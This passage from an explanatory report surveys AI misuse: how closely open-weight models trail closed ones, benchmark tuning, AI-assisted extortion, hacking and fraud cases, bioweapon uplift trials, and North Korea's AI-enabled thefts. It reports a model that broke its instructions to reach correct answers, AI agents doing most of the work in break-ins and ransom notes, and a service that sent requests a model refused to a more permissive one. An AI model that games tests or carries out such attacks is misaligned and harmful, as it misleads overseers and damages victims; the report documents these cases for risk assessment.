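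The formula also shows why long tasks are harder to run on a small machine. Epoch AI assumed about 8,000 tokens of text, but a model that reasons at length may write 20,000. The working memory then grows to about 15 gigabytes, leaving room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters unless the user finds ways to save memory.

Epoch AI's data from May 2026 allow a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash is the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in February 2026, and a model of that size fits on one gaming card. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0, February 2025) and OpenAI's o3 (147.3, April 2025), which implies a lag of 10 to 12 months. The margin of error runs from 141 to 151, so the lag could be about six months. This is only one model, but its score gives no sign that the gap has closed for people with a single card.

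Such models are already useful for some kinds of harm. In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Puri, a researcher at RAND, examined scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach a fixed, fairly modest score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He then broke past cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and faked images into steps, and measured how much computing the steps would take with models under 30 billion parameters. A single older data-centre chip or a high-end Mac could handle most of them, and ten of the older chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could handle any of them.

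Puri measured computing needs, however, and did not run the campaigns. He concedes that models of this size may not yet be good enough for all of them. Writing a persuasive message is a short task that a small model can repeat thousands of times, whereas breaking into a network requires the model to follow a plan for hours. A programmer who commented on the LessWrong analysis and uses both Opus 4.6 and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model reports that the smaller one automates a lot of boring work but needs close supervision. That need could be less of a problem for a fraudster than for someone who hopes the model will supply skills they lack.

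### How far to trust the figures

Developers can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks without making it equally good at real work. CAISI's results suggest that this happened to some degree with GLM-5.2. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private test that CAISI wrote, which involved rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42% and 78%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in ability, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

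Epoch AI warns that small models are especially likely to be tuned in this way, so the real lag on a gaming card may be longer than 6 to 12 months. Correct answers can also mislead. In tests by the AI security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 broke its instructions on some tasks, though it also succeeded at attacks with several stages (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

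Easy benchmarks also make the lag look smaller. On one set of high-school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2, V4-Pro and every closed model that CAISI tested scored at least 97%, so the test can no longer distinguish between them. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* deals with this by comparing models on benchmarks from their own era.

But private benchmarks may overstate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through third-party hosting companies, whose software sometimes makes a model perform slightly worse. OpenAI has also had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks in the LessWrong analysis, which could have raised closed models' scores. The estimate of 8 to 10 months may therefore be too high, but the lag differs enough between public and private tests that four months is probably too low for general work.

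Open-weight models also struggle with long tasks, or did until recently. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 because it lacked the hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results in December show that an open-weight model running on a server can catch up on long attacks too. The July test networks had no human defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms, so a real break-in would be harder for both open and closed models.

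Tests can also underestimate open-weight models. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for example through better instructions, extra tools or further training. AISI made no special effort to do this with the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a short set of instructions that Z.ai had supplied. People who have downloaded a model can keep improving it for months after the tests.

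The biggest unknown is what the leading companies keep to themselves. Both Raschka and Epoch AI warn that closed developers may reach a capability level privately before any public model does. If a company has a capability for four months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches the released version three months later, the measured lag is three months but the true lag is seven. Restricted releases can also make the measured lag too short. Only selected defenders got Mythos Preview at first, so a comparison of public models would start counting from a later date. Those extra months are useful to defenders with access to the private model, but outsiders can't count on them because they don't know how many there are.

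The lag also overstates how much more useful closed models are to an attacker. CAISI measured the closed models' hacking ability with their outer safeguards switched off, but most attackers can only use the public versions, where the safeguards are on and the developer monitors use. For them, an open-weight model that is five months behind may be the best one available for an attack.

### Who decides to publish

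The lag is short because a few companies, most of them Chinese, choose to give away models that are expensive to make. In the LessWrong analysis, the results for Chinese open-weight models alone are basically the same as those for all open-weight models as far back as July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. By Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model on 3 December was Amazon's Ergo, which had been released two days earlier and was 177 days behind the frontier. Without the Chinese models, the lag that day would have been six months instead of three.

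The companies also decide whether and when to release a model's weights. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Epoch AI's data list several Alibaba models, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through the company's service. Meta, whose Llama models were once the leading open models, kept its Muse Spark model closed in April 2026.

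Epoch AI attributes the progress of models that run on gaming cards to distillation, better graphics cards, and open developers increasing their training compute about as fast as closed ones. Someone has to pay for that compute, and the open developer Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, although the stock market valued it at $65 billion by July 2026. Investors who pay that much may eventually want the company to charge for its best models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise argues that the long-run path of open models depends more on economics than on ability.

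If the Chinese developers stopped publishing their models, the lag would grow by a day every day until Amazon or another developer published a better one.

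## What have individuals and small groups gained from AI so far?

Thieves have gained the most from misusing AI so far. Police statements, an indictment and AI companies' reports on their own customers describe break-ins, extortion and fraud in which AI did much of the work. The evidence on biological weapons, by contrast, comes mainly from experiments in which volunteers try a safe version of part of the task, with or without AI, so it measures what AI might add to a hypothetical attack.

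### Break-ins and extortion

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data and demand money from the owners. The victims were at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers, emergency services and religious institutions, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. Particle News' *Anthropic details AI-driven extortion spree as it tightens safeguards on Claude* puts the demands at roughly $75,000 to more than $500,000.

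Claude Code is an AI agent that can run commands and work through long tasks as well as answer questions. The criminal used it to look for weak points, collect passwords and get into networks. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025), Claude Code also chose which files to take, worked out suitable ransoms from stolen financial records, and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic found the campaign by investigating its own customers. Ransom demands are a poor guide to the damage because some victims refuse to pay and all of them have to clean up afterwards.

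A South Korean case offers better evidence about AI's contribution, because the alleged ringleader started using AI partway through the alleged thefts. In October 2026, Seoul police accused seven people of stealing 8.2 million personal records from more than 90 hospitals, private academies and businesses over 13 months. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that 38 victims suffered losses and that the group demanded 360 million won ($272,000) from them, or about $7,000 each.

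The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) writes in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* that the alleged ringleader in a South Korean hacking case relied on ordinary software that scans websites for flaws until late August 2026. He then added a coding agent and Artex, a system that automates the practice break-ins companies pay experts to carry out, and got into 60 companies in 44 days, compared with about 30 in the whole of the previous year. His rate rose from two or three a month to about forty. He may also have picked easier targets or become more skilled, but neither probably explains all of the sixteenfold increase.

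He told investigators that he had learned from YouTube videos and blogs, but he was not a beginner. He had spent about three years carrying out mock attacks for a security company. The police said that attacks on this scale used to take a whole hacking organisation. So AI seems to have let one fairly skilled man do the work of a team, rather than given a novice the skills of an expert.

Lee (2026), in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, reports that investigators again found traces of Artex that autumn, in attacks on South Korean banks. The attacks affected about 25,000 customers of Shinhan Bank, and the stolen details included their incomes and loan limits. A week into the crisis, nobody had identified the attacker.

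The evidence about real beginners is thinner. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a novice who breached 14 companies by having agents do the routine work, but who left large gaps in his work. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who reportedly used agents to breach more than 100 company websites for about $50. In another case, Reuters reviewed data showing that Russian-speaking criminals had used the coding assistant Cursor to help break into a Belgian chemical company and at least six other firms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX's Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (2026).

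The fullest account of a lone attacker comes from Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked 42 targets connected with European politics, including parties, news outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14. With Claude's help, the activist developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the widely used website software. The exploit worked on at least four sites. In one break-in, the activist obtained about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions. The activist then exposed people linked to the targeted movement by building a dark web search engine where anyone could look them up by name.

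The same report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them broke into a software company and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also stole login tokens, which let a thief into an account without a password. It copied more than 2,100 sets of them from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

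In the operations Anthropic describes, AI's contribution was labour, at a speed and on a scale that one person could not otherwise manage. None of the operations used a kind of attack that defenders had never seen. People still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the results, and in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step. These findings support a narrower claim than Anthropic's conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, and says that they are not typical.

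A larger sample gives a better idea of ordinary misuse. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to make attack tools such as malware. The sample leaves out anyone who avoided detection or ran a model on their own computer.

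Criminals did not need the most capable models to do any of this. The hackers in Anthropic's 2026 report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and open-weight models can already match the Opus models of early 2026 on many hacking tasks. Banning these hackers from Claude therefore hinders them less than it would have a year earlier.

### Fraud and propaganda

Fraud needs less technical skill than hacking, and the sums can be much larger. SecurityWeek's *3 Charged in Scheme to Use AI to Impersonate CEOs and Attorneys* (November 2026) reported the indictment of three people accused of using AI to pose as company executives and lawyers in order to steal about $129 million. They often targeted accounting departments, whose staff can send money when someone senior tells them to. If the accusation is true, the scheme involved more than 400 times as much money as the South Korean gang demanded.

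AI also lets a small business deceive large numbers of people. Anthropic found that an app studio in China was running more than 20 dating apps on which about three-quarters of the profiles were AI characters. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, who had to buy credits to keep talking. The studio hired real people for video calls, which the AI could not do convincingly. A year earlier, Anthropic had caught someone selling other scammers a tool that wrote dating messages for them, whereas the studio's AI held the conversations itself.

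Propaganda has been less successful. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible interest. The operations with the widest real audiences relied on state radio and television, which small actors don't have.

### How an uplift trial works

Uplift is how much using AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with using the other tools available. A case like the South Korean one gives only a rough idea of uplift, because nobody knows how the man would have done over the same 44 days without AI. An uplift trial estimates it by comparing people who use AI with a group who have only the other tools.

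Researchers recruit people with little relevant training and assign them at random to two groups. One group may use AI and the internet, and the other only the internet. Random assignment makes it likely that the groups start out about equally able. Everyone attempts the same task, and assessors who don't know which group a person belonged to score the results. If p₁ is the success rate with AI and p₀ the rate with the internet alone, the usual measure is the risk ratio:

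risk ratio = p₁ / p₀

A ratio of 2 means that AI doubled the chance of success. A rise from 1% to 2% gives the same ratio as a rise from 40% to 80%, so the underlying rates matter too. When few people succeed in either group, chance can change the ratio a lot, so researchers also report a range of plausible values.

The early trials were small and tested written work rather than practical tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. In a 2023 classroom exercise, students without scientific training got chatbots to provide worrying information, but there was no comparison group without chatbots. RAND then assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a language model from the summer of 2023. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were, but with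 so few teams, only a very large effect would have been detectable. Anthropic later measured a 2.53-fold improvement in a small planning trial of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025.

### Plans and computer work

Gupta and colleagues ran a far larger planning trial themselves. Amazon, where most of them worked, wanted to know whether an unreleased model would help non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. They recruited 527 people, of whom 139 worked on biology. Participants in the biology group had taken at least one relevant university-level course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Each played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties.

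Some participants had the model from the start, some had only the internet, and some made a plan with the internet on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. The researchers counted the uplift as material only if the rise in a score was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the score's scale, for both new and revised plans.

The biology plans did not pass that test. Experts judged the instructions in 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans to be as good as an expert's, but the more sceptical of the two expert panels put the average chance of delivering the weapon at 7% and the chance of mass casualties at 2.6%. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. After Amazon retrained the model and strengthened its filters, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. A test this strict can miss a modest effect, so AI may still have helped somewhat where the test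 found no material uplift.

The results were very different when novices had to answer specific technical questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that the odds of a correct answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 4.16 times as high for novices with AI as for those with the internet alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The share of correct answers rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly 3.4-fold, which is still a large effect.

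The different tasks probably explain much of the difference between the two trials' results. A model may correctly answer a technical question that a novice would struggle with, but an attack plan has many parts, and one good answer does little to improve a plan that is weak elsewhere. The trials also used different models.

In November 2026, before releasing its model Beam, the company Reflection ran a trial comparing it with Kimi K3 rather than with the internet. Anyone could already download Kimi K3, so this comparison is more useful to a company deciding whether a release would increase the risk of misuse. But the trial was small, its result was not statistically significant, and the participants only wrote plans. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that such a trial leaves out laboratory skill, troubleshooting and access to materials.

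### In the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had free use of a well-equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They had 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They received safety training, but no protocols and no technical help from staff. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

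Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The risk ratio was 0.79, but with so few successes the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The result was therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

The researchers had planned the trial expecting many more people to succeed, 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To get more out of the data, they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI would multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

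The AI group also made more partial progress, getting further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. They did best at growing cells, where they succeeded about six days sooner than the internet group. They did worse when they needed the model to analyse genetic sequences and recommend the right ingredients, because the models often got these wrong and novices could not tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Over the eight weeks, the AI group lost faith in its models, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

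The trial also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The researchers supplied the building, equipment and ingredients, and divided the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified. In other ways the trial made the work harder, because participants could not study at home or ask an expert, and had only four hours of training in using AI. But people who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells, so more practice with them might not have helped much.

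### Did AI double or triple the chance of success?

Amodei has written that measurements from mid-2025 suggested models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in some areas relevant to biological weapons. The 2.53-fold result from Anthropic's planning trial falls within that range. The figures from the two 2026 trials of novices show that whether his claim holds more widely depends on which areas he means.

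| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*) | 27.7% | 5.1% | 5.4 |
| Questions on human pathogens (same trial) | 41.3% | 10.4% | 4.0 |
| Growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Three core laboratory tasks (same trial) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |

For computer work, Amodei's range looks right or even low. For laboratory work, the trial neither confirms a doubling nor rules it out. The chance of a true doubling or more is about one in eight, by a rough calculation from the range that Hong and colleagues give for a typical task. A tripling lies outside that range. Amodei's statement therefore fairly describes knowledge and planning, but it would be wrong to read it as a measured doubling of a novice's chance of making a weapon.

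The real effect could be larger than these trials suggest, for two reasons. Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, and nobody has published a laboratory trial of similar size with the models of late 2026. Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology could gain more, because they can ask better questions and recognise a bad answer. The radicalised microbiology student would fit that description better than the "disturbed loner".

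### What AI does not supply

An attacker needs materials, laboratory skill, money, secrecy and persistence as well as knowledge, and a shortage of any one can stop an attack. Suppose that someone has a 20% chance of getting the materials, then a 5% chance of doing the laboratory work, then a 25% chance of spreading the result without being caught first. Multiplying these made-up figures gives a 0.25% chance of success. If AI doubles the chance of doing the laboratory work, the total doubles too, but only to 0.5%. It rises much further if AI improves all three chances.

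Hackers don't need most of the things on this list. Their targets are online, they need no laboratory, and they can use computing power that someone else pays for. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign on stolen API keys, codes that let a program use a paid AI service at the owner's expense. These lower requirements are probably the main reason the harm so far has been digital.

Even hackers find secrecy difficult. One ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of his own server and several of his login details, and the alleged South Korean ringleader is in custody. A data thief can do plenty of damage before being caught, but an early mistake is a greater risk for someone who spends several months building a weapon, because the police can stop the project before it hurts anyone.

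Developers lose sight of people who use AI models on local hardware to develop weapons of mass destruction, but suppliers can still notice unusual orders, neighbours a laboratory, and friends a change in behaviour. Pan and Cheng (2025) therefore go too far when they argue, in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, that such models make it impossible to detect these people.

The need for persistence is easy to overlook. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour and offered a bonus for completing the study, yet 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions. An attacker may be better motivated, but would face months of failure without the pay, supplies or safety training the participants had.

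AI can help people develop conventional weapons once they have the equipment. Anthropic discovered a cell in northern Yemen that used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers to write the guidance software for a rocket. The cell already had the rocket, somewhere to launch it and relevant expertise, but its test launch seems to have failed. Within hours, its members were asking Claude what had gone wrong, a kind of troubleshooting that used to require tacit knowledge.

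AI agents and hired laboratories could fill some of the gaps in biology. A cloud laboratory carries out experiments, often with robots, for customers who send instructions over the internet, so the customers need neither manual skill nor a lab of their own. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have outperformed the median human expert at designing DNA fragments, at laboratory automation, and on a test of getting past the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes the ability to order materials and direct experiments, so he expects these gaps to narrow.

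However, hiring a laboratory makes secrecy harder, because the laboratory can refuse the job or call the police. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that a separate AI system check every order an agent places, stop the dangerous ones and refer them to a person. It warns that a newly designed sequence could pass a check that only compares orders with known threats. Hiring a laboratory therefore makes up for an attacker's lack of skill only if the attacker can also deceive the laboratory.

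### What has not been seen

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes five cases of biological research that could help someone develop a weapon. They are the closest thing to real biological misuse that an AI company has made public. The users were working scientists, some with links to the state or the military, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. In one case, the company's filters kept the researcher on its weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In another, a reselling service took requests that Claude would refuse and sent them to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat.

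AI-assisted break-ins, extortion and fraud are now well documented, and experienced criminals have clearly gained from them. A small group could plausibly go further and use AI-assisted hacking for physical sabotage. Some of the ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could remotely control the current in home electric-car chargers, though Anthropic does not report that they did so. AI could also plausibly help a partly trained biologist get past problems that would otherwise have ended an attempt to make a biological weapon.

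No public case shows AI helping a small actor carry out a biological attack or kill large numbers of people by any other means. An attack of that size would be hard to miss, so the lack of one on record is good evidence that none has happened. Preparations are much harder to detect, especially if someone uses a downloaded model and has not yet ordered anything.

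## What can a poor, sanctioned state such as North Korea do with AI?

North Korea already uses AI to steal money and secrets. It is far too poor to compete with the leading AI companies, but its hackers rent the same models as everyone else, and at least one group has begun to run models it has downloaded. The hackers also work for a government that pays for their training and won't arrest them, which no criminal gang can offer its members.

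### Chips, people and false names

North Korean research on AI goes back to the 1990s. *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (Kim, 2024) describes work on forecasting air pollution, monitoring the vibration of hydroelectric turbines and, during the pandemic, checking whether people wore masks properly. Other researchers applied AI to wargaming and surveillance. Kim cautions that secrecy and sanctions make any assessment of the country's current abilities extremely speculative. The survey also predates the open-weight models that probably matter most to North Korea now.

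North Korea's weak point in AI is hardware. It has few chip plants, and outsiders know of none that could make a modern AI processor. UN sanctions have banned other countries from selling it electrical equipment since 2017. It reportedly smuggles in graphics processors, which would fit the way it obtains oil and luxury goods. There is no reliable public count of how many it has.

Computers abroad can partly make up for this. Someone with a false name or a front company can rent chips by the hour from a cloud provider. Kim warned that North Korea could use cloud services to evade sanctions, but gave no evidence that it had done so. Knowledge is even harder to keep out. North Korean scientists kept working with foreign scholars until recently, and a training method can be shared by email.

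The government also places IT workers in foreign companies under false identities. Most are there to earn money, but according to 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains*, some have permission to steal their employers' intellectual property, and some look for AI development jobs, which give them training as well as a salary. The same paper mentions Research Center 227, a new AI unit of North Korea's military intelligence agency, located near the universities that produce the country's hackers. It introduces this with "reporting suggests", so the centre is best treated as unconfirmed.

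### Fake applicants

To get hired under a false identity, an IT worker needs a convincing CV, quick answers in English and a face that matches the documents, and AI can now help with all three. 38 North describes a worker who got an interview with an AI organisation through a recruiter in Florida, then copied the call's subtitles into a language model and used its answers to the technical questions. The interview seemed to go well, and about 20 other companies showed interest in the worker the same day. This account comes from one investigator's unpublished notes from March 2025, but the paper reports numerous instances of the same trick.

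North Korean IT workers had found other ways past identity checks before they began using deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, video or audio of people) more widely, which 38 North dates to the third quarter of 2025. Some workers altered their voices, sometimes to sound like women, and used AI noise cancellation to hide background noise. The North Korean hacking group Kimsuky also used AI-generated images in a July 2025 email attack on a South Korean military-related organisation (*N. Korea-backed hacking group uses AI deepfake to target S. Korean institutions*, The Korea Times, 2025).

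Fake applicants seem to have become much more common. The head of Pindrop, a security company, said that North Koreans sent one in every 343 job applications in 2025 and one in every 47 in 2026 (Sabin, 2026, *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist*). That is a sevenfold increase, but the 2026 figure covers only Pindrop's customers, who may be unusually attractive targets. Better detection could also explain part of the increase, and Pindrop benefits when employers worry about fake applicants.

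### A weak team with good tools

In April 2026, the security company Expel described a North Korean group it calls HexagonalRodent. *Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026) explains that the group offers well-paid jobs to software developers who work with cryptocurrency, then sends them a coding test with malware hidden inside. The group infected more than 2,000 computers and, over three months, copied cryptocurrency wallets worth as much as $12 million. The amount it could spend may be smaller, because some owners protect their wallets with a separate physical device.

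The group used AI at nearly every stage. An AI design service built the website of one fake company whose coding tests carried the same malware, though Expel could not confirm that this company belonged to HexagonalRodent. AI also produced portraits of invented executives. Two new hacking tools were written entirely by AI, which Hutchins could tell because the group had accidentally leaked some of its prompts. The group also asked American models to inspect its coding tests for malware. Some targets had checked the tests the same way and then publicly exposed the fake recruiters, so the group probably wanted to learn what a model would detect.

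OpenAI played down its part, telling Expel that a few accounts had asked about matters with legitimate uses, such as recovering passwords, and that its models had refused or redirected the more openly malicious requests. That may well be accurate, but OpenAI could see only the group's activity in ChatGPT, and the group also used the coding assistant Cursor.

Hutchins considers HexagonalRodent relatively unsophisticated and suspects its members may have started out as fraudulent IT workers. If so, AI is helping North Korea get more out of people who would not qualify for its best teams. How much more is unknown, because the group's main malware existed before Expel began watching and there is no record of its earnings without AI.

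AI may also be helping North Korea's best hacking teams. In April 2026, suspected North Korean hackers stole almost $600 million in two thefts. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reports that investigators at TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, think the hackers used AI to choose targets and design exploits. The thefts were much more sophisticated than earlier ones, but that alone is weak evidence that the hackers used AI, since they had been improving for a decade without it.

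### Models on its own machines

The South Korean security company Genians reported in August 2026 that Kimsuky had set up language models on its own server. Kimsuky spies on diplomats, soldiers and researchers for North Korea's military intelligence agency, and also targets cryptocurrency. Genians spent months studying logs from servers that the group used to control infected computers, and found three programs for running downloaded models: Ollama, GPT4All and Msty. Ollama had created the security keys it generates when first started, so the hackers had run the program.

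The hackers had also connected a model to a collection of documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, as this is called, a program searches the collection for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model, which bases its answer on them. A spy agency could use it to find the few valuable pages in thousands of stolen files. Genians also found speech-recognition software, which could transcribe recorded calls and meetings so that they could be searched too. The logs show that the hackers had built a document database, but Genians does not establish that it contained stolen files.

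Much of what the hackers had saved was elementary, including Korean blog posts on how to use a language model in C# programs and how to turn speech into text. Genians found no large training datasets or retrained models, so it concluded that the group was still learning to build existing models into its tools. Both this account and the attribution to Kimsuky come from this one company. The attribution relies on familiar hacking methods and on North Korean spellings in text the operators typed.

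Running a model offline hides the group's activity from the developer. Hutchins mentions that in 2025 Anthropic recognised several North Korean hackers as they opened accounts and banned them before they could send a prompt. Nobody can ban Kimsuky from a model on its own server. The developer has no log of the group's prompts, so investigators can't check later what the group was planning. The group can also analyse stolen documents without showing them to an American company that might warn the victim.

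But the group still uses closed models. Genians found that an operator had written a question in Korean about how to switch off a reporting feature in Microsoft's security software, translated it into English with Google Translate and pasted the result into ChatGPT. The operators also worked in Cursor. They presumably found these services better or more convenient than what they could run themselves, so losing an account still sets them back. Using local models didn't hide their activity, since Genians learned all this from the operators' own servers.

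The report does not name the models that Kimsuky ran. If Kimsuky had only one or two gaming graphics cards, the models were probably about a year behind the frontier, which is good enough for sorting documents and writing emails.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It was the biggest cryptocurrency theft ever, more than four times the previous record of about $1.5 billion, which North Korean hackers took from the exchange Bybit in 2025.

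The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with, according to the exchange's incident report as summarised in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but by then the hackers had learned what his job was and whom he worked with.

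In September, they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. They posed as a fake company, took him through several rounds of interviews, including a video call with its supposed chief executive, and asked him to download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, the hackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that approves transfers.

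The money was gone in as little as 20 minutes. Sabin cites a TRM Labs finding that the hackers began preparing only 36 hours beforehand, which seems to contradict Binance's figure of five months. TRM Labs probably means preparations visible on the blockchain (the public ledger of cryptocurrency transfers), such as setting up wallets to receive the money.

Two days after the theft, the FBI blamed North Korea, which denied involvement. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reports that the FBI connected the attack to a campaign known as TraderTraitor. Several blockchain investigation companies had independently reached the same conclusion, so the attribution looks solid, although the public has not seen all the evidence. By 3 November, investigators and exchanges had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, leaving nearly $3.5 billion missing.

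Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the only new thing about the attack was that the AI belonged to the victim. The hackers otherwise relied on a poisoned software tool, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused passwords and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," he says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Cybore sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has a reason to draw attention to fake interviews, but his list matches Binance's account.

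Segal shows that the hackers did not need their own AI, but does not show whether they used it. Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research and deceive targets. The invented company and its chief executive resemble what HexagonalRodent made with AI, but no public evidence shows that the Binance hackers used AI to make theirs.

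The laundering was plainly automated. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that the money passed through about 12,000 wallets in some 40,000 transactions, reaching a new wallet every 25 seconds. But the analysis company Elliptic thinks people were supervising an ordinary program, not an AI agent. Those people may not have been North Korean, since Michael Barnhart, who has tracked the country's hackers for years, says TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage.

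So the Binance theft is weak evidence that AI has made North Korea's best hackers more dangerous, but it shows that a poor state can benefit from AI that somebody else has paid for and installed. Companies increasingly give their internal AI tools permission to read files and run commands for staff. Someone who takes over an employee's computer may be able to use those permissions without owning AI chips or opening an account with an AI company.

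### What a state can do that a gang can't

The Binance hackers could be patient largely because they worked for North Korea. When they lost access to the first engineer's computer, they spent the summer looking for another way in and returned through a colleague. A gang that needed money within weeks would probably have looked for an easier victim. North Korea can also run several teams at once, so TraderTraitor can spend months on one exchange while HexagonalRodent steals from individual developers.

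North Korea's territory protects its hackers from arrest after an attack. Police arrested the alleged leader of the South Korean gang that used AI to rob hospitals and businesses, but they can't arrest someone in Pyongyang. That safety lets the state keep its experienced people and learn from its failures. Greig reports figures from the analysis company Chainalysis showing that suspected North Korean hacks caused more than $13 billion in losses from 2021 through 2026, and that the average loss per attack rose from $50 million to $185 million.

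The advantage could be even greater in biology. Most of the novices who tried laboratory work with AI in 2025 failed, and they often didn't notice when their models gave them misleading answers. A state can employ trained biologists who would spot such errors, and it can supply them with a laboratory for years. The US government has long judged that North Korea has an offensive biological weapons programme. There is no public evidence that the programme uses AI, but it would have more of the other things an attack requires than a lone attacker would.

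Other countries can sanction or bomb a state, but not a loner. North Korea's rulers would also have particular reason to fear an epidemic, because it could spread back into their country, where health care is poor. They have much less reason to fear the consequences of theft, because the country is already under heavy sanctions and its nuclear weapons make military action against it very dangerous. The main penalty for the Binance theft so far has been the loss of the frozen money.

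### Why AI is not like the bomb

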